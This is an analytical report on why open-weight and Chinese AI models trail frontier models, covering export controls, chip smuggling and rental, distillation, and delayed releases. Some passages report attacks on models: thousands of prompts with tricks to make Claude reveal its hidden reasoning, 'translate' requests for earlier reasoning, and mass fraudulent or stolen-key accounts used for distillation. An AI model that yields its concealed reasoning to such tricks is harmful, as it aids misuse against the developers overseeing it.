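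Every one-year window in the before-and-after test on Epoch AI's capability scores contains at least one change in the chip rules. The restrictions tightened after both o1 and R1, which should have lengthened the lag of Chinese followers and could have hidden any benefit from the publications. Only the scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers, both from 2020, avoid this overlap, but Epoch's index does not go back that far.

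### Why the rules act late and unevenly

The date of an export rule is a poor guide to when followers ran short of chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800s. V3 came out in December 2024, 14 months after the US government barred the export of that chip to China. A company that buys chips before a ban can keep training on them for years, and falls behind only as its rivals move to newer ones.

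Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before the controls took effect and smuggled in others through shell companies, according to *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025). AI Frontiers reports that one shell company illegally obtained over two million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a supply that lasted until 2024. China also reportedly imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips legally that year.

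The rules applied to the sale of chips, so Chinese companies could also get around them by renting banned chips in foreign data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It is also suspected of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so.

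The US government tried to close the rental loophole in November 2026 with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An operator now needs a licence to use controlled chips in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, too late to affect any existing estimate of the lag.

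Loosening the export rules may not change China's chip supply either. After the January 2026 relaxation, President Trump said China had bought no H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that the Chinese authorities no longer trust American suppliers and would block purchases even if companies wanted to buy.

Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, the 2028 forecasts imply that Huawei's chips will provide about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

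Huawei's chips are also harder to use. Their software is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for several more years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

Some developers have managed the switch to Chinese chips. Z.ai built GLM-5 entirely on them, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the project cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is more chips than Cottier and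 Bye found running at Horinger.

### Studies of the controls' effects

The most quantitative recent study, by Jin and colleagues, counted forks of language-model projects on GitHub around major US policy events. A fork is a copy of a shared software project that a programmer makes in order to modify it. Chinese-associated projects gained an average of 0.143 forks per project per week around these events, while American-associated projects gained 0.012. The difference was largest when the events directly restricted access to advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

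These results support the idea that controls pushed Chinese developers towards open software and greater efficiency. They don't show whether the models got better or worse, since most people who fork a project never train a leading model. They may also exaggerate the effect of the controls. If the policy events include the AI Diffusion rule, some of the new forks could be due to R1, which came out five days later.

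Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that export controls could have opposite effects on the open-weight lag. A chip shortage makes Chinese models weaker, but it may also lead companies to publish more of their weights, which makes the lag look shorter. Jin and colleagues note that Z.ai and Moonshot both moved towards more open releases as the controls tightened, though R1's success probably encouraged them too.

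AI Frontiers reviewed the evidence without a statistical model and found that controls on chipmaking tools had badly slowed China's production of advanced chips. It also found that Chinese companies had built almost no AI data centres abroad. But the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve those models to customers. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

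The article's conclusion about models has weaker support than its conclusion about chipmaking. For chipmaking, it considers what would have happened without the controls, in which case China's main manufacturer could have bought the most advanced Dutch machines from 2019. For models, it mostly compares Chinese and American benchmark scores. A small gap in 2025 shows that Chinese developers kept up, but it doesn't show how well they would have done with more chips. Neither study estimates how many months the controls added to the lag.

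### Two readings of a steady lag

The lag has stayed roughly level or grown slowly since early 2025, so one can argue that the controls had little effect. Chinese developers had access to stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-4 in May 2024, two months before Meta, which could buy any chip it wanted.

The other reading is that the controls worked, but followers' growing knowledge cancelled out the effect. Followers learned a great deal from the R1 paper and the many open projects that came after it, and could have been expected to get closer. Chinese executives' complaints fit this reading. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. A failed forecast also fits this reading. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year,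 but by December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 on the ECI.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a simpler explanation. Ho's tentative guess is that the gap in total compute has hardly changed, and that the gap in capability has stayed constant for that reason. A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a follower, both sides' compute grows c-fold a year, and better methods make each unit of compute a-fold more effective every year. If the follower adopts those methods d years after the leader, then

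lag in years = (ln k + d ln a) / (ln c + ln a).

The training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year. With a tenth of the leader's compute and no delay in adopting methods, a follower trails by about 11 months if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, and by about seven months if it improves tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for that rate. Seven months is also Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models. The lag stays constant as long as the compute gap and the growth rates do.

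In the model, a change in compute could easily hide the effect of a publication. If publications completely removed a six-month delay in methods, which was Epoch AI's guess for DeepSeek in January 2025, the lag would shrink by about two and a half months at the slower rate of efficiency gains. Growth in the compute gap from tenfold to 17-fold at the same time would cancel that reduction. At the faster rate, the lag would shrink by a little over three and a half months, and the gap would have to grow from tenfold to 32-fold to cancel it. Data on Chinese compute are too poor to rule out at least the smaller increase.

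Ho is unsure of this explanation because the gap in training compute has grown somewhat and the best models have not always used the most compute. Reasoning training also raised efficiency much more than most innovations do, and laboratories adopted it at different times, so growth has not been steady since 2024.

The formula also predicts a longer lag than most recent estimates show for Chinese models. With a tenfold compute gap and a six-month delay in methods, it gives 11 to 13 months, about twice as long as those estimates. Either the relevant compute gap is smaller than tenfold or followers have some other help, such as the outputs of stronger models.

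Easing the controls would have been a good test of this explanation, because the lag should shrink if the controls had been holding followers back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But China refused to buy the chips, which prevented the test. The November 2026 rule may provide the opposite test. If rented chips were important to Chinese developers and the government enforces the rule, their lag should grow as they start new training runs.

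### Followers that can buy any chip

Since 2025 the open-weight lag has mostly been the lag of Chinese developers. Of the seven open-weight releases that ended the waits on the ECI, the first two, Llama 3.1-405B and Phi-4, came from the American companies Meta and Microsoft. The other five, beginning with DeepSeek-R1, came from Chinese companies. The series therefore switched from followers with free access to chips to followers under export controls just as DeepSeek published its method. That change could have lengthened the lag even if every developer learned a lot from DeepSeek's paper.

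The most widely used open-weight models are also Chinese. In the week of Kimi K3's release, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all open-weight and Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Some American companies, including Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines, are still trying to compete.

Followers outside China provide a partial test of this explanation, because the export controls don't restrict their access to chips. If chip access were the main obstacle, these followers should be closer to the frontier than Chinese developers are.

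| Follower outside China | Result | Chinese comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 16 months to match GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2: 14 months |
| Mistral, Medium 3 (May 2025) | ECI of 134.9 | DeepSeek-R1, released in January: 139.3 |
| Meta, three Muse Spark models (2026) | 4.6 to 6.9 months behind on the ECI at release | Kimi K3: 4.4 months; GLM-5.2: 6.9 months |
| Amazon, Ergo (2026) | 177 days behind on the Progress Index in December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 93 days |

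None of them did clearly better than the Chinese companies. The two scores in the second row come from Epoch AI's December 2025 data, and their 90% intervals do not quite overlap. Mistral is the weakest test of the four because it has far less money than Meta or Amazon and may have had fewer chips than DeepSeek, even though it was free to buy them.

xAI is a stronger test. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns Colossus 2, yet xAI's Grok 4.5 was 6.9 months behind at release. A company can evidently have plenty of chips and still trail by as much as Chinese developers do. It may have started late, hired less experienced researchers or used its chips for something else.

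The comparison is weaker evidence of how much the controls have held China back. DeepSeek and Moonshot may be better at developing models than Meta or Amazon. If so, they could match American followers with fewer chips and still come much closer to the frontier with more.

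## Distillation and unreleased models as rival explanations

In distillation, a follower sends questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. It can start on the day the leader releases the model, without reading anything about how the model was made. The GPT-4 report, the o1 announcement and the DeepSeek-R1 paper each came out on the same day as the model they described, so dates alone cannot show whether followers gained from the document or from the model. Leaders also decide how long to hold back a finished model, which changes the measured lag even if followers work at the same pace.

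### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. As Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger one gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that online services don't reveal those probabilities in enough detail, so followers train on the written answers instead. Leaders do the same with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

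The most useful answers for distillation include the model's reasoning, which most leading companies hide. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks it stopped because it feared distillation. Followers have tried to obtain the hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning, and then used the few that worked on a larger scale. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

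Closed American companies also distil their rivals' models. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models in this way to train Grok, according to a press report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). xAI also had plenty of chips, but it was still 6.9 months behind with Grok 4.5.

### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek provided the clearest public evidence when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The table shows the scores that Epoch AI compiled:

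| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore make a small model look close to its teacher on one test and far behind on another.

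The distilled 32-billion-parameter model also beat a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, by about 26 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA. This comes closest to a direct comparison between learning a method and learning from a model, but the result may not hold for much larger models.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to convert such results into compute savings. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH scores. Ho suspects that single benchmarks exaggerate the gain, and so looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings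 from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this patchy evidence, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a developer that cares only about a narrow skill.

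A saving of that size would shorten the lag considerably. The simple model relating lag to compute gave 11 to 13 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a six-month delay in methods. If distillation lets the follower achieve the same results with a third of the compute, the estimate falls to about eight months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. But threefold is only one reading of "several-fold", and a smaller compute gap would explain the measured lag just as well.

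In the same model, a constant saving shortens the lag but doesn't keep shrinking it. Distillation could thus help explain why followers stay so close with so little compute, but not a change in the lag after any particular paper. It could explain such a change only if followers started distilling more, or better, at about that time.

### What followers still have to do themselves

Distillation works mainly in the early stages of post-training, when a model learns to imitate examples. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model must learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Distillation helps most when a follower enters a new field, such as advanced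 physics problems, and needs a first set of worked answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a good way to start off a model's reasoning, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that distillation matters more now that models are trained with reinforcement learning, because a follower can use a leading model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap* that a big training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with a model like Claude Fable 5 would be extremely expensive and slow, and might not work better than a grader the follower had built for the purpose.

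The cost argument weakened two months later, when Anthropic reported that Alibaba had made over 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. That is enough to grade a very large run, and a company using stolen access keys doesn't pay the normal price. But Anthropic describes the campaign mainly as a way to collect written-out reasoning for fine-tuning, not as grading, so Thompson's argument still lacks direct evidence.

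Researchers also don't know how to choose a teacher. One of the best open collections of reasoning examples came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, an old model by 2026 standards, and Lambert and Brand report that many people have tried and failed to make a better collection with stronger models. They add that nobody has caught up with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 by training on those models' answers, which anyone could do if distillation were enough by itself.

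### What the leading companies allege

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after R1 came out. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised ways to get past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In September it also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

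Anthropic has given the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to these companies through IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, details that matched particular employees. Its September report added campaigns by other Chinese laboratories, of which Alibaba's was by far the largest.

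| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | Written-out reasoning, agent tasks, software engineering | September 2026 |

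Anthropic's estimate for Alibaba rose quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower that can react this quickly to a release doesn't need publications to learn where the frontier has moved.

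It is hard to tell from these figures how much the accused companies' models improved. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. Ho notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag in months.

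The exchange volumes also don't match the companies' ranking. MiniMax made almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, and Alibaba made far more than either. But in July 2026 Lambert and Brand put Moonshot and Z.ai at the front of the open-weight field, with DeepSeek and Alibaba as close competitors. This is only a rough check, because the companies may also have used other American models or made exchanges that Anthropic did not detect.

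Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Alibaba had released versions of Qwen 3.5 in February 2026 and of Qwen 3.6 by April. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May onwards could have helped train only versions released after that. If Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train the earlier versions, it must have come from earlier exchanges.

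Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers. It has a commercial interest in the matter, supports export controls, and argues that distillation makes Chinese companies look more innovative than they are. Three American security agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, went further in September, accusing six Chinese companies of distillation and calling it "the core — not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

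The companies' responses are harder to find. DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data may have included text from OpenAI's models, which is not an admission of the deliberate distillation OpenAI alleges. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

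### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). If he is right, distillation partly explains why K3 lagged Fable 5 by so little.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, little more than a month before Kimi K3 came out, so distillation from it is unlikely to have had a large effect on K3. Lambert concludes that it probably had none. Fable 5 could still have helped Moonshot with later models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also said there was no evidence for the IP theft claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had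 distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

Anthropic's September report gives limited support to Kratsios's claim. It mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The target was presumably Fable, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of answering some Kimi users' requests with Claude and keeping the exchanges for training. None of this shows that Fable's answers improved K3, or that Moonshot could have collected enough of them in a month. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, so they are more plausible sources of training data.

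### Models that leaders hold back

Estimates of the lag compare release dates, but a model's abilities exist from the day its training ends. The two ways of counting are related by

measured lag = training lag − leader's delay + follower's delay,

where the training lag is the time between the ends of the two training runs, and each delay is the time from the end of training to release.

Leading developers can take months to release a model after training it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Llama 3.1-405B came out 16 months after GPT-4's release, but more than 23 months after GPT-4 finished training. For Fable 5, Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

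Chinese developers have usually published their weights within hours or days of finishing a model, or perhaps a week, according to Lambert and Brand. If leaders typically waited 114 days to release a finished model in 2026 and followers waited a week, the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in the first half of the year would mean that followers finished training comparable models about seven and a half months later. Followers' delays may be growing too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing the weights, and Lambert thought it could take another month before outsiders could use so large a model at scale.

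A change in these delays can change the measured lag even if the training lag stays the same. If the leader's delay fell from 218 days to 114 between 2023 and 2026, that alone would have added 3.4 months to the measured lag, more than the rise of about two and a half months that followed the o1 and R1 disclosures. But two models from different companies, one with an assumed date, are not enough to establish such a trend, and nobody has published the delays for most of the models in between.

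While a leader holds a model back, followers also cannot distil it. The effect on the lag depends on whether they need the model's answers to catch up. Suppose a leader finishes training on 1 January. One follower works independently and matches the model ten months later. Another needs the leader's answers and matches the model six months after its release. Each follower releases its own model as soon as it matches the leader's.

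| Leader's delay | Independent follower: measured lag | Independent follower: training lag | Distilling follower: measured lag | Distilling follower: training lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 months | 10 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 6 months | 12 months |

With the longer delay, the independent follower seems to have halved its lag without becoming any faster. The distilling follower has fallen four months further behind, but its measured lag is unchanged. So if leaders hold models back for longer, the measured lag may shrink or stay the same while their real lead grows.

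Some models never become fully public. Anthropic does not offer Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and as of September 2026 it had seen no attempts to distil them. Brand expects the most capable models to become less and less accessible, while models just below the frontier become cheap and common. Lambert wrote in February that no leading laboratory would soon risk giving up open access to its models, because its business depends on that access. If Brand is right, scores for released models will become a poorer measure of how far ahead the leaders are.

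Followers can apparently come close to a model even when access to it is restricted. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking, according to Ruberry. Z.ai could hardly have drawn this ability from Mythos, but it may have drawn some of it from public models. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain hacking ability even from exchanges that contained little about hacking.

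### Telling distillation from publication

The clearest evidence that publication influenced followers comes from methods published without a model to copy. Within a year of the Chinchilla paper, Meta followed its rule and trained the largest LLaMA model on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so Meta could not have got the rule from the model's answers. The paper clearly changed what Meta did, but this doesn't show that the lag shrank, because leaders could apply the rule too.

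OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed little about how they trained their recently released models, and no scaling disclosure comparable to *DeepSeek-R1* has appeared since January 2025. Followers have still stayed about as far behind as before, so they evidently did not need a steady supply of major papers from the leaders. Distillation could be the reason, but so could followers' own research, the R1 recipe and the many smaller papers that built on it.

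DeepSeek could query o1-preview for four months before releasing R1, so R1 itself is ambiguous evidence. But R1-Zero had no examples of reasoning to imitate, and the same kind of training also worked on a Qwen base model older than o1. The method therefore works without distillation, though DeepSeek could still have used some of OpenAI's outputs in R1.

Release delays could be used to test statistically how much followers depend on distillation. If followers work independently, each extra month that a leader holds a model back should shorten the measured lag by a month, but if they depend entirely on distillation, the delay should not affect the lag. Researchers would need the dates on which leaders finished training a few dozen models, which companies rarely disclose.

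Comparing skills could also help distinguish the effect of distillation from that of published methods. Distillation should shorten the lag first in the skills that followers asked leading models about most, such as agentic coding, and only after a model that is good at them becomes available. A published training method should help wherever a program can check the answers, even if there is no strong model to copy.

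The most direct test would be to train the same base model twice with the same recipe, once on answers from a leading model and once on answers from a much older open model. Brand considers it an open question how much the results would differ. He doubts that any paper will answer it, because a company that published the result would have to reveal how it extracted the leader's reasoning.

A sudden loss of access would also be informative, but bans on individual accounts have not caused one. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second set. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. If so, Moonshot's lag should grow more than Alibaba's in the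 months after a cut-off, even if both can still read every paper.
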